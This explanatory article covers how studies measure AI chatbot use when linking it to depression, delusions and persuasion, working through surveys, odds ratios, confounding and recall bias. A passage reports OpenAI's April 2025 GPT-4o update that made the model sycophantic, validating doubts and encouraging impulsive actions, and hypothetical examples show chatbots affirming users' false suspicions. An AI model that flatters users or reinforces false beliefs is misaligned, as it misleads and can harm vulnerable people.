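# Measuring exposure in studies of how AI chatbots affect their users

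## Exposure, outcome and the basic problem of measuring chatbot use

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer requests in ordinary language, and people use them for work, schoolwork, health questions, advice and company. Researchers who study how this use affects people take much of their vocabulary from epidemiology, the study of who falls ill in a population and why. The *exposure* is the chatbot use whose effect a study tries to estimate, including its amount, purpose and content, and the system a person used. The *outcome* is whatever the exposure may change.

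The outcomes fall into three kinds. The first is mental health and social life, including depression, anxiety, loneliness and time with other people. The second is beliefs, up to the delusions that some users have developed in long conversations. The third is persuasion, or whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's opinion or decision, for example about how to vote.

Estimating any of these effects requires knowing who used a chatbot, how much and for what, but researchers who collect detailed data on use tend to have few participants. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes two preprints on delusions that analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The research team drew partly on the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that collects chat logs from people who have suffered AI-related psychosis, so its collection has no ordinary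 users for comparison. In persuasion experiments, researchers typically supply the conversation, so they know exactly what participants read during the study but not what they read at home. Surveys reach thousands of people but record very little about each person's use.

### The Perlis survey

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a much-discussed survey of this type by Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026. The survey collected answers from 20,847 adults in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, who filled in an online questionnaire between April 20 and May 27, 2025. Participants had opted in through a commercial panel supplier. The researchers set quotas for each state and weighted the answers to match the census.

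The researchers measured exposure with one question, "How often do you use the following technologies or products?" Participants answered it for "Artificial intelligence (AI)", choosing among seven options from never to multiple times a day. More than half (54.4%) chose never, 5.1% chose every day and 5.3% chose multiple times a day. The researchers combined the last two groups into a class of 2,152 daily users, 10.3% of the sample. They also asked the question using other terms, such as generative AI, and got nearly identical answers.

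The outcome was the score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and clinicians typically treat 10, the threshold for moderate depression, as the point for referral. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural residence, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, or about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). People who used it multiple times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users, slightly less than the once-a-day group, which makes it harder to argue that scores rise steadily with use. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression, rounded to 30% in the abstract.

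The abstract is misleading about how the link varied with age. It singles out "younger users", but the results show the association in the two middle age groups, and the estimate was larger in the older of the two.

| Age | Participants | Daily AI users | Odds ratio for at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 1,855 | 214 | no significant association |
| 25–44 | 8,156 | 1,159 | 1.32 (1.13–1.54) |
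| 45–64 | 6,651 | 624 | 1.54 (1.24–1.92) |
| 65 and over | 4,185 | 155 | no significant association |
| All | 20,847 | 2,152 | 1.29 (1.15–1.46) |

The lack of a detected association in the groups at the two ends is weak evidence of safety. Those groups had only 214 and 155 daily users, so a real association as large as those in the middle groups could easily have gone undetected.

Participants could also tick whether they used AI for personal use, work or school. Only personal use was significantly associated with depressive symptoms, at 0.31 points on the PHQ-9. Because 87.1% of daily users ticked personal use, the answer does little to distinguish between them. The results also don't establish that the associations for personal use, work and school differ from one another, even though only the first was significant.

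Perlis and colleagues wrote that their data were consistent with personal AI use worsening depression, but "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use", or with neither effect. They added that unmeasured factors, such as an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, might explain the pattern.

### Odds and risks

Some of the news coverage was less careful, partly because odds are easy to misread. The *risk* of an outcome is the share of a group that has it. Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, against 25.9% of everyone else. The *risk ratio* is therefore 1.24, meaning that before any adjustment, daily users were 24% more likely to have at least moderate symptoms. The *odds* are the share with the outcome divided by the share without it. For daily users that is 32.0 divided by 68.0, or 0.47, and for everyone else 25.9 divided by 74.1, or 0.35.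 The *odds ratio* is therefore 1.35, which adjustment reduced to the published 1.29.

The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, but the two are nearly equal when an outcome is rare. For example, risks of 2% and 1% give a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. Depression on the PHQ-9 was common in this sample, so the two ratios differ more. South First (2026), an Indian news site, wrote that daily users were about 29 percent more likely to report signs of depression. But the risk among the others was 25.9%, so an odds ratio of 1.29 implies a risk of about 31% among daily users. That makes daily users roughly 20% more likely to have moderate symptoms, or about five extra people in every hundred.

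Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, called the correlations trivial in size in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a set of comments gathered for journalists. That is a fair description of the association on the PHQ-9 scale. But five people in a hundred would still be a serious matter if AI use had made them depressed, so the dispute depends on whether the association is causal.

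### What "every day" leaves out

The question was about "Artificial intelligence (AI)", which a respondent might take to include a chatbot, a photo filter or the summary above a page of search results. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* reported the answers as chatbot use. It also described personal use as including advice and emotional support, neither of which appears in the answer options printed in the paper.

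The wording of a survey question may considerably affect how much chatbot use people report. Verasight's *Half of Americans rarely or never use generative AI* reports a poll of 1,000 adults from late June 2025, a month after the larger survey closed. Its question named ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as examples. About 19% said they used such tools at least daily and 30% said they never did, compared with 10.3% and 54% in the earlier survey. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but the gap makes the 10.3% an uncertain estimate of daily use among Americans.

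A person who asks a chatbot one question over breakfast and a person who talks to one for four hours at night can both truthfully say they use it "every day". That answer doesn't include minutes or number of messages. It also leaves out when they started, so someone who took up ChatGPT in its first weeks in 2022 counts the same as someone who began in April 2025.

The exposure measure in the depression paper also does not separate one AI tool from another. The Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025), from the same survey project, estimated that half of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. In a commentary on the survey, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, Lee (2026) objects that general-purpose chatbots differ too much from companion chatbots, which developers often design for emotionally engaging conversation, to count as a single exposure.

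The largest gap in measuring exposure may be the content of use. Lee divides "personal use" into solving practical problems, seeking guidance or reassurance, and returning for companionship, and predicts that companionship and emotional validation will be more strongly linked with depression. People also move between these uses, which a survey question asked only once cannot record. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, uses the term "relational drift" for when someone who came to a chatbot for ordinary tasks ends up confiding in it.

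*Beyond Frequency*, an October 2026 analysis of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. When the researchers added eight purposes to the model, searching for information, translation and creative work were associated with fewer symptoms, while writing help, programming and companionship were associated with more. A single measure of frequency can miss such opposite associations because they can cancel out. The average student also scored 4.27 on a five-point frequency scale, which left little room to distinguish heavy users from the rest. The results give Lee's prediction only mixed support, since the coefficient for companionship (0.039) was smaller than those for writing help (0.060) and programming (0.057). All of these associations are small.

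Researchers still use the simple measure of whether a person has used AI. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who had used generative AI for health questions had 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression and 52% greater odds for anxiety than those who had not. This exposure is narrower than the one in the Perlis survey, which is an improvement, but people with symptoms have an obvious reason to ask about them, and the university stressed that the findings do not show causation.

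### Confounders and study designs

A more detailed question would still not show why users and non-users differ. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both exposure and outcome and so creates an association between them. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, suggested social isolation as a possible confounder in his comment for the Science Media Centre. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on mood, and that 40 of 100 isolated people and 10 of 100 other people are depressed. If 50 of the isolated people and 10 of the others use a chatbot daily, and depressed people in each group are as likely to use one as the rest of their group, then 21 of the 60 daily users are depressed (35%), against 29 of the remaining 140 people (21%). The risk ratio is 1.7, entirely because of isolation.

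Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for social media use, which was not correlated with AI use, and their results did not change. They did not adjust for isolation or psychiatric history.

Their survey was a *cross-sectional study*, which records exposure and outcome at a single point in time. Someone who became depressed in 2023 and started using ChatGPT in 2025 would give the same answers as someone who started using it in 2023 and became depressed in 2025. A *cohort study* follows people over time. Researchers might enrol 200 daily users and 800 others, none of them depressed, and find a year later that 20 of the daily users (10%) and 40 of the others (5%) have become depressed. The risk ratio is 2, and the chatbot use clearly came before the depression. Isolation could still explain the difference if isolated people were more likely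 both to use chatbots and to become depressed.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the exposure. If a computer randomly assigns 500 people to use a chatbot and 500 to go without, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of isolated people, and will also be roughly alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. A separate problem is that some people may not do as the researchers ask.

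### People in the wrong group

Errors in the answers themselves are a separate problem, because they put people in the wrong exposure group. The *sensitivity* of a question is the share of truly exposed people whom it classes as exposed, and its *specificity* is the share of truly unexposed people whom it classes as unexposed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people truly use a chatbot every day. A question with 80% sensitivity would class 160 of the 200 as daily users and miss the other 40. If its specificity were 95%, it would correctly class 760 of the remaining 800 people and wrongly count 40 as daily users. If Verasight's 19% were the true share of daily users in the Perlis sample, and everyone who claimed daily use was telling the truth, the sensitivity of the Perlis question would be only about 54%.

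The effect of such errors on a result depends on whether they are related to the outcome. Error is *non-differential* when it does not depend on the outcome, so that depressed and healthy people misreport their use at the same rates. Suppose that 40% of true daily users and 20% of other people are depressed, a risk ratio of 2. After the misclassification above, 72 of the 200 people labelled daily users are depressed (36%), as are 168 of the other 800 (21%), so the observed risk ratio falls to 1.7.

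*Differential* error depends on the outcome, and it can produce an association even when chatbots have no effect. Suppose they have none, and 25% of people are depressed in both groups. Sensitivity is still 80% for everyone and specificity is still 95% for people who are well, but specificity falls to 90% for depressed people because a few of them overstate their use. The group classified as daily users now has 60 depressed people out of 210, and the rest has 190 out of 790. The odds ratio is 1.26, very near the 1.29 in the Perlis survey, although only ten more depressed people in a sample of 1,000 chose the wrong answer.

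These numbers are invented, but they are relevant to a disagreement about the Perlis result. Ellis argued that correcting for poor self-reports might shrink that result to zero. If the error were non-differential, as in the example above, correction would make the result larger. His argument holds only if the error is differential, with depressed people overstating their use. Ferguson said that they are known to do this with technology in general, though he cited no study of chatbots. Perlis and colleagues had no logs or other records of use to check the self-reports against.

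## What to count as exposure: amount, purpose, content and system version

Logs would have settled the argument about the Perlis survey only if researchers had first decided what to look for in them. A complete record of one woman's April might show that she opened ChatGPT on 26 days, sent 700 messages and spent 14 hours on it, nearly all of that time on spreadsheets. On two evenings she told it about her divorce, and on one of them it agreed with her that her sister had been plotting against her. She is almost a daily user, a very light user of emotional support, and someone whose chatbot agreed with a suspicion that may be false. Which of these counts as her exposure depends on the effect a study is trying to estimate.

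| Dimension | Unit | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use | Yes or no, within a stated period | How many people has the technology reached? |
| Frequency | Days per week | Has use become a habit? |
| Time | Minutes per day | Does use cut into sleep or company? |
| Messages | Messages sent per day | How much back-and-forth do people have? |
| Tenure | Months since first use | Do effects build up, or fade with novelty? |
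| Purpose | Share of conversations begun for each purpose | Do people seeking comfort fare differently from people seeking code? |
| Self-disclosure | Personal statements per conversation | Does confiding in a chatbot replace confiding in friends? |
| Model's replies | Share of replies showing a given behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim | Do the replies change what people believe? |
| System | Product, model version, date, memory on or off | Does the result apply to another chatbot, or to this one next year? |

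People who have used chatbots for a long time may not use them often. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 181 applied psychology students in Belgium between October 2025 and March 2026, and 73 of them (40%) had used chatbots for their mental health. Of these, 29 had been doing so for a year or more. But 50 of the 73 said they did so rarely, only seven did so weekly and nobody did so daily, and most conversations lasted under 15 minutes. A study that used length of use to estimate amount would classify some of these students as heavily exposed even though they rarely used chatbots for this purpose.

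Minutes and messages are not interchangeable, because a person can send one message and read the answer for ten minutes, or leave the window open all afternoon. Relational drift is a reason to record self-disclosure separately from purpose, and to record purpose for each conversation rather than for each person.

The last two rows of the table concern the chatbot. Its replies are the part of the exposure that can persuade anyone, and experimenters can vary the dose of a trait such as warmth. Some people use more than one system. Among the Belgian students, 70 used ChatGPT and 19 used Snapchat's My AI, so at least 16 used both. With memory, a setting that lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation to the next, two people who send the same message to the same product may get different replies.

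### How definitions drive prevalence

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health show how much the choice of what to count matters. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reported the lowest figure for any group of young people covered here, from the OxWell survey of pupils in England. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, reported a figure seven times as high. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, reported a still higher figure for adults under 50.

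| Survey | Share | What counted | Period | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxWell (Dolan) | 2.7% | Choosing general-purpose chatbots from a list of sources of mental health support | Past year | 24,132 pupils in England, mostly aged 11–18; February–May 2025 |
| McBain and colleagues | 19.2% | Asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21; November 2025 |
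| Ueda and colleagues | 35.3% | Using generative AI or chatbots to discuss or deal with mental health concerns | At least one day in a typical week | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49; October 2025 |

Wording could explain nearly all of the gap between the first two rows. Age explains a little of it. Among the Americans under 18, about 16% had asked a chatbot for such advice (before weighting). The larger difference is in what a respondent must have done to answer yes. In the American survey, one question about feeling nervous, asked two years ago, is enough. An English pupil probably wouldn't think of the same question as a source of mental health support in the past year. More than half of the American users said they asked for such advice "hardly ever". The share of all respondents falls to 8.2% if only those who asked at least monthly are counted, and to 3.2%, close to the English figure, if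 only those who asked at least weekly are counted. A stricter reading of the question would therefore be enough to close the gap, though this doesn't prove that the English pupils applied a weekly standard.

Asking about chatbots in a list of sources probably also lowers reported use. Ueda and colleagues asked the same people both ways. When asked directly, 35% reported weekly use, but only 343 respondents (19%) listed generative AI tools among the three sources they usually turn to, and 111 (6%) listed dedicated mental health chatbots. At most 25% therefore listed either kind. The comparison is rough because the limit of three choices will have pushed some people's chatbot off the list.

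The gap between the two American surveys is harder to explain by wording. Their weekly figures are 3.2% and 35%. Some of this elevenfold difference may come from the broader phrase "discuss or deal with", and some from age. But the invitation to the second survey described it as a study of attitudes to seeking help for mental health, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point. Such a sample will include many people who talk about their problems, to chatbots as well as to therapists. Ueda and colleagues warn against treating it as nationally representative.

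The recall period does not explain the whole difference either. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports a survey that also asked about the past year. Of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, 25% had used AI chatbots for this purpose, nine times the OxWell figure. Nearly 8,000 OxWell pupils dropped out before the questions on support, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because about 92% of them would have had to be chatbot users to bring the total to 25%. The surveys also differ on support beyond chatbots. The University of Oxford (2024) reports that under 1% of young people in an earlier OxWell wave had used online or helpline support of any kind, whereas the Youth Endowment Fund puts online support alone at 53%. The two surveys seem to have measured very different things as "support", and neither number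 should be used as the national rate until someone puts both questions to the same pupils.

Other surveys also show a drop from any use to regular use. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports a survey by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which one in three people used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily. The headline uses "therapy" to cover all three purposes. The drop is steeper in the Belgian student group, from 40% with any experience to 4% with weekly use.

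The widest range in circulation, 3% to 70% of AI users, appears in a review by Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*. The two ends measure different things. The 3% comes from Anthropic, which classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with Claude as "affective", a category that included practising conversational skills. The 70% comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, in which 72% had used AI companions. For emotional or mental health support, the review's table gives 12% from the same survey.

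The share of conversations about a topic also differs from the share of people who have them. If 100 people have 100 conversations each, and only 30 of them discuss their feelings, in ten conversations each, then 3% of conversations are about feelings and 30% of people have had one. The share of people depends on who is counted. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a share of adults who already use generative AI. If 70% of adults use it, a third of users is about 23% of all adults.

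Bodner and colleagues' own estimate is 27% of AI users, though they stress that the underlying surveys differ widely. The estimate deserves little weight because some of the surveys they averaged, including an earlier one by McBain's team that gave 13.1%, reported a share of all young people, not just of those who use AI. Surveys that verified who was answering also averaged 19%, compared with 35.8% for the rest.

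McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The strict definition required a real, identifiable person asking for help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad one accepted any conversation with some mental health content, which could include a student's essay on depression, and 4.90% met it. The broad figure is 23 times as large, and the definition accounts for the entire gap because everything else stayed fixed.

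### A threshold for "heavy use"

Researchers who measure amount often divide users into groups, and they must choose the cutoffs. Ueda and colleagues asked on how many days in a typical week people used AI for mental health concerns, and for how long on those days. They classed people as heavy users if they used it daily for any length of time, on five or six days for at least 30 minutes a day, or on three or four days for at least an hour a day. By this definition, 99 people, or 5.5% of the sample, were heavy users.

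Under this rule, someone who spends five minutes a day, or 35 minutes a week, is a heavy user, but someone who spends 25 minutes on six days, or two and a half hours a week, is not. Nor is someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every Sunday. The abstract describes the heavy users as "regularly spending hours" on these discussions, but only 64 people in the whole survey reported more than an hour a day, so at least 35 of the 99 heavy users did not.

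The researchers tried two other definitions of heavy use. One counted everybody who used AI on at least five days a week, however briefly. The other required at least an hour a day on three or more days. They report that the share of heavy users stayed similar and that the main associations, including the link between heavy use and suicidal thoughts, kept their direction. But an association can keep its direction while its size changes a good deal, and groups of similar size need not contain the same people. Every definition also relies on the same two answers, so comparing the results cannot show whether people reported their use correctly.

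Moving from heavy use to any use changed much more. People with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). For any weekly use the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36), which is no association at all. A survey that had asked only whether people used AI for their mental health would have missed the finding that Ueda and colleagues consider most worrying. (Their models predict AI use from symptoms, so they give no estimate of what AI use does to symptoms.)

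### One name, several treatments

Even a study that measures minutes of chatbot use exactly must specify what kind of use it is measuring. Estimating causal effects usually requires the *consistency assumption*, which says that each treatment label refers to a single treatment. Write Y(1) for the depression score a person would have after a year of daily chatbot use, and Y(0) for the score the same person would have without it. Under consistency, the score that researchers record for someone who did use a chatbot daily is that person's Y(1). The assumption fails when "daily chatbot use" covers several treatments with different effects, because then no single Y(1) exists.

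What a study estimates in that case is a blend. If a chatbot has k versions, version j changes the average score by dⱼ, and a share pⱼ of users has version j regardless of their mood, then the estimated effect is

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₖdₖ.

Suppose one version has no effect and another raises the score by 3 points. A study will find an average effect of 0.3 points if a tenth of users have the harmful version, and 1.5 points if half do. Two teams could correctly report these results a year apart, and readers would think they disagreed. Versions that differ only in ways irrelevant to the outcome, such as a new typeface, don't cause this problem.

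Chatbots change like this while keeping their names. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. By the company's account, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

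OpenAI published explanations on April 29 and May 2. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide a release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory could make the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. By its account, this was one of several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

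The Perlis survey ran from April 20 to May 27, 2025, and its depression questionnaire covers the previous two weeks. A daily ChatGPT user who answered on April 21 had not yet used the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. One who answered on May 2 had used it for several days of those two weeks, and one who answered on May 27 had not used it in the previous two weeks. The survey put all three in the same exposure group. A few days of flattery probably did little to the average score in a sample of 20,000. In a study of delusions, however, a handful of conversations may matter a great deal, so those days could be the most important part of the exposure.

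Researchers could also learn from the episode because users did not choose the update. A team with dated conversation logs could compare April 25 to 28 with the weeks on either side, and the people in the comparison would be largely the same. Ideally, the logs would also record the model version. A survey can at least record the date each person answered and the product they used most.

### Choosing a measure from the mechanism

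A sensible rule is to write down how the chatbot is thought to produce the outcome, find the step where the chatbot is involved, and measure the quantity that matters at that step over the time the process would take.

If chatbots make people lonely by displacing time with others, the relevant measure of exposure is minutes of use, particularly in hours when company was available. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a report they would otherwise have written alone has lost no time with others. Days of use per week is a poor substitute because it leaves out how long people spend. Under this hypothesis, the content of a conversation matters mainly because it affects how long the person keeps chatting, so an evening spent on recipes should do as much harm as an evening of confiding. If it doesn't, displacement is probably the wrong explanation. Researchers would also need to know how much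 time each person spent with others beforehand, because someone who was already usually alone has little of that time to lose.

To test the hypothesis that chatbots reinforce false beliefs, researchers need to count the replies that affirm the belief and calculate how often the chatbot agreed when the person raised it. This requires the text of the conversations, the model version and the memory setting, which matters because a chatbot with memory can bring the belief into a new conversation. Researchers also need to know how firmly the person held the belief before the first affirming reply. Time spent with the chatbot is a nearly useless measure here. A programmer who debugs with a chatbot for three hours receives no affirming replies, while someone whose chatbot agrees four times in ten minutes that the neighbours are spying receives four. If the programmer does this every day and the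 other person had that conversation once, a survey question about frequency of use would put the programmer in the high-exposure group and the other person in the low one.

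## Self-reported use: accuracy and recall bias

Few researchers have access to the conversations they would need to count a chatbot's affirming replies. Most ask people how often they use a chatbot and treat the answer as the measure of exposure. The effect on a study's results depends on how large the errors in these answers are, and on whether people with depression or delusions make different errors from healthy people with the same habits.

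### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, and all four are difficult when the question is about chatbot use. A person must understand the question, recall the relevant occasions, estimate an amount from them, and edit the estimate into an answer they are willing to give.

Respondents asked "How often do you use it?" have to decide what counts as a use. Ten questions typed into the same window over a working day could be one use or ten. The wording also affects who answers. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked new psychotherapy patients at a German university hospital whether they had ever consulted "an AI chatbot" about mental health, and gave ChatGPT as the only example. They avoided the term "large language model" because they expected patients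 who knew little about AI to skip the question. However, patients who confide in a companion app may answer no because they don't think of it as something like ChatGPT.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) explains why people have trouble recalling their use of digital media in general. People struggle to remember things they do often and in the middle of other activities, because the occasions are so alike, and much media use consists of very brief interactions. A woman who asked a chatbot for a synonym at nine, a recipe at six and advice about her marriage from ten until midnight will probably remember only the marriage advice a month later. Her self-report would be fairly accurate about emotional conversations but not about total use.

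People may also report using services they have mostly stopped using. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* compared answers with logs from about 320 people. Of these, 289 said they actively used Facebook, but the logs recorded time on it for only 206. For Instagram, the counts were 304 and 301. Some of the people with no logged Facebook time may have used it on a device that the logs did not cover. Others may have been describing an old habit. Similarly, someone who tried Claude in the spring and then went back to ChatGPT might still report using both.

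Few people count their chats, so self-reported use is an estimate. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, a 2026 review, points out that a question about hours per week requires people to reconstruct many episodes and add them up. One study in the review found a correlation of 0.38 between such estimates and logged time on social media, and another found 0.04, which is almost no relation. Someone who has ten chats of under two minutes and one of twenty minutes each day could in good faith report twenty minutes or an hour a day, which comes to two hours and twenty minutes or seven hours a week.

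Finally, people may know the right answer and not give it. In the American survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody else. About 28% had told a friend and 16% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, so a study that asked parents about their children's use would miss most of it. Young people who also hid their use from the survey would be counted as non-users, and few of them are likely to have told anyone else, so the true share who told nobody else is probably higher. Respondents under 18 had a reason to be careful, because the researchers reached them through adults in the same household.

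Patients may also report using a chatbot but withhold the content of their conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes such cases. A yes-or-no question about use would classify these patients correctly but miss the content, which is the information most relevant to delusions.

### Reported use against recorded use

*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, and her colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits on average and 0.44% of the public's, and a small number of students accounted for most of the students' AI visits. The researchers also asked the public sample how often they used AI, and the answers had a correlation of 0.329 with the browsing record. Random error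 large enough to produce a correlation this low would badly weaken any association between self-reported use and an outcome.

Part of the gap comes from the record itself. Participants had to use the Chrome browser, and their histories did not include phone apps. Someone who uses ChatGPT every night, but only in its phone app, would truthfully report daily use and have no recorded use. A visit also counts the same whether it contains one question or fifty. AI's share of all visits, the measure behind the averages above, falls when a person browses more, even if their use of AI stays the same. The 0.329 is therefore the agreement between two imperfect measures, and people's answers may be closer to their total use than it suggests.

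Research on other media gives little reason to think that better records would close the gap between reported and logged use. Parry and colleagues pooled 66 comparisons of the two, 49 of them about phones, from 44 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). The correlation was lower, at 0.25, for questionnaires on "problematic" use. The average reported amount was within 5% of the average logged amount in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 of the others and too low in 23, so no simple correction, such as subtracting a fifth from everyone's answer, would work.

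The figure of three in 49 describes group averages, in which one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, so individual answers could be a good deal less accurate. Later papers sometimes repeat the figure as if it described individual people.

This distinction also limits what one can learn from *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Voncken compared survey answers from 24 people to ChatGPT histories that 24 people had exported and donated, and designed the survey questions to match what he could calculate from the histories. The amounts agreed fairly well. Sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same, and the survey group reported roughly 2.5 more sessions a week.

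Descriptions of use differed between the survey and the logs. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, and the share who typically wrote one short sentence was 42 points lower. The median person in the survey named two kinds of task, whereas the median history contained four. Programming and translation accounted for much of the difference. Voncken concludes that surveys easily miss short, one-line and technical exchanges. When asked about a typical prompt, people may well think of the message that opens a conversation and forget short follow-ups such as "make it shorter."

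Each group was so small that one person could move a percentage by about four points, and Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the people, and some from the automatic method he used to sort prompts into tasks. The lack of linked data matters even more for the result that looks reassuring. The two distributions would have matched perfectly even if people had reported each other's amounts in reverse order, with the lightest users giving the heaviest users' amounts and so on, which would have made nearly every answer wrong.

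### Recall bias

*Recall bias* is differential error that arises when people with the outcome remember or report their past use differently from people without it. Someone who has been depressed for months may look for a cause in their habits, remember the late-night chats and report heavy use, while a healthy person with the same habits has no reason to look back.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on an outcome such as depression. Of 10,000 people, 2,000 are heavy users, and 10% of heavy users and 10% of everyone else have the outcome. People with the outcome are more likely to call themselves heavy users, whether or not they are, so their self-reports have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for people without it.

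| | Truly heavy users | Of these, report heavy use | Truly not heavy users | Of these, report heavy use | All who report heavy use | All who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the outcome | 200 | 160 | 800 | 120 | 280 | 720 |
| Without the outcome | 1,800 | 1,080 | 7,200 | 720 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,240 | 8,000 | 840 | 2,080 | 7,920 |

Among people with the outcome, the odds of reporting heavy use are 280 to 720, or 0.39. Among the others they are 1,800 to 7,200, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 1.56, although the true one is 1. The higher sensitivity and the lower specificity each account for 40 of the 280 people, and either difference alone would give an odds ratio of 1.26. A larger sample would only make the false result more precise.

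The totals would not reveal the problem. In this example, 2,080 people report heavy use and 2,000 are heavy users, so a comparison of overall amounts, like the one in Delft, would show close agreement. Yet 760 heavy users did not report heavy use, and 840 other people did. Only usage records linked to each person, for people with and without the outcome, would reveal the problem.

Concealment can push the result the other way if people with the outcome are ashamed of how much they use a chatbot. If their sensitivity is 0.40 and their specificity is still 0.90, like everyone else's, 160 of them report heavy use, the odds ratio is 0.76, and heavy use appears to protect people. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which of these distortions a survey has.

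Research on phones suggests that mood affects reporting. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier work in which people who misjudged their use by more tended to be more depressed and lonelier. This supports part of Ferguson's argument about the Perlis survey, but his argument requires these errors to be overestimates, and they could also be underestimates.

*Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes in its review of earlier work that studies linking heavier screen time to lower well-being have typically relied on self-reports, while studies with device logs typically find weak links or none. This pattern suggests that feeling low affects people's answers, or that some people give high ratings on any questionnaire, because random error alone would make the self-reported association the weaker of the two.

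*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, also found that self-reported social media use over the past year correlated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but phone-tracked use did not. The difference was small, with a coefficient of only 0.05 for self-reported use. The tracking also covered a shorter period than the past-year question, so it may have missed the use related to these symptoms.

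### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Epidemiologists have spent two decades on a similar problem with mobile phones. Interphone, which ran in 13 countries between 2000 and 2005, was a *case-control study*, in which researchers ask people who have a disease (the cases) and comparable people who do not (the controls) about their past. Compared with people who had never used a mobile phone regularly, the heaviest tenth of regular users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, but light and moderate users had a lower risk. Hardly anyone thought that phones protect against cancer, so the lower risk among light and moderate users raised doubts about the higher risk among the heaviest users.

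Network operators keep records of calls, so researchers could check people's memories against them. *Recall bias in the assessment of exposure to mobile phones* (Vrijheid, Armstrong and colleagues, 2009) compared the answers of 212 cases and 296 controls with operator records covering an average of two years. Both groups reported, on average, about 0.81 times as many calls as they had made and about 1.4 times as much call time. Individual errors were large, but the average errors were virtually the same for cases and controls, which seemed to be evidence against recall bias. One possible sign of bias was that cases overestimated their use more the further back the question reached, while controls did not, although few people had records going back that far.

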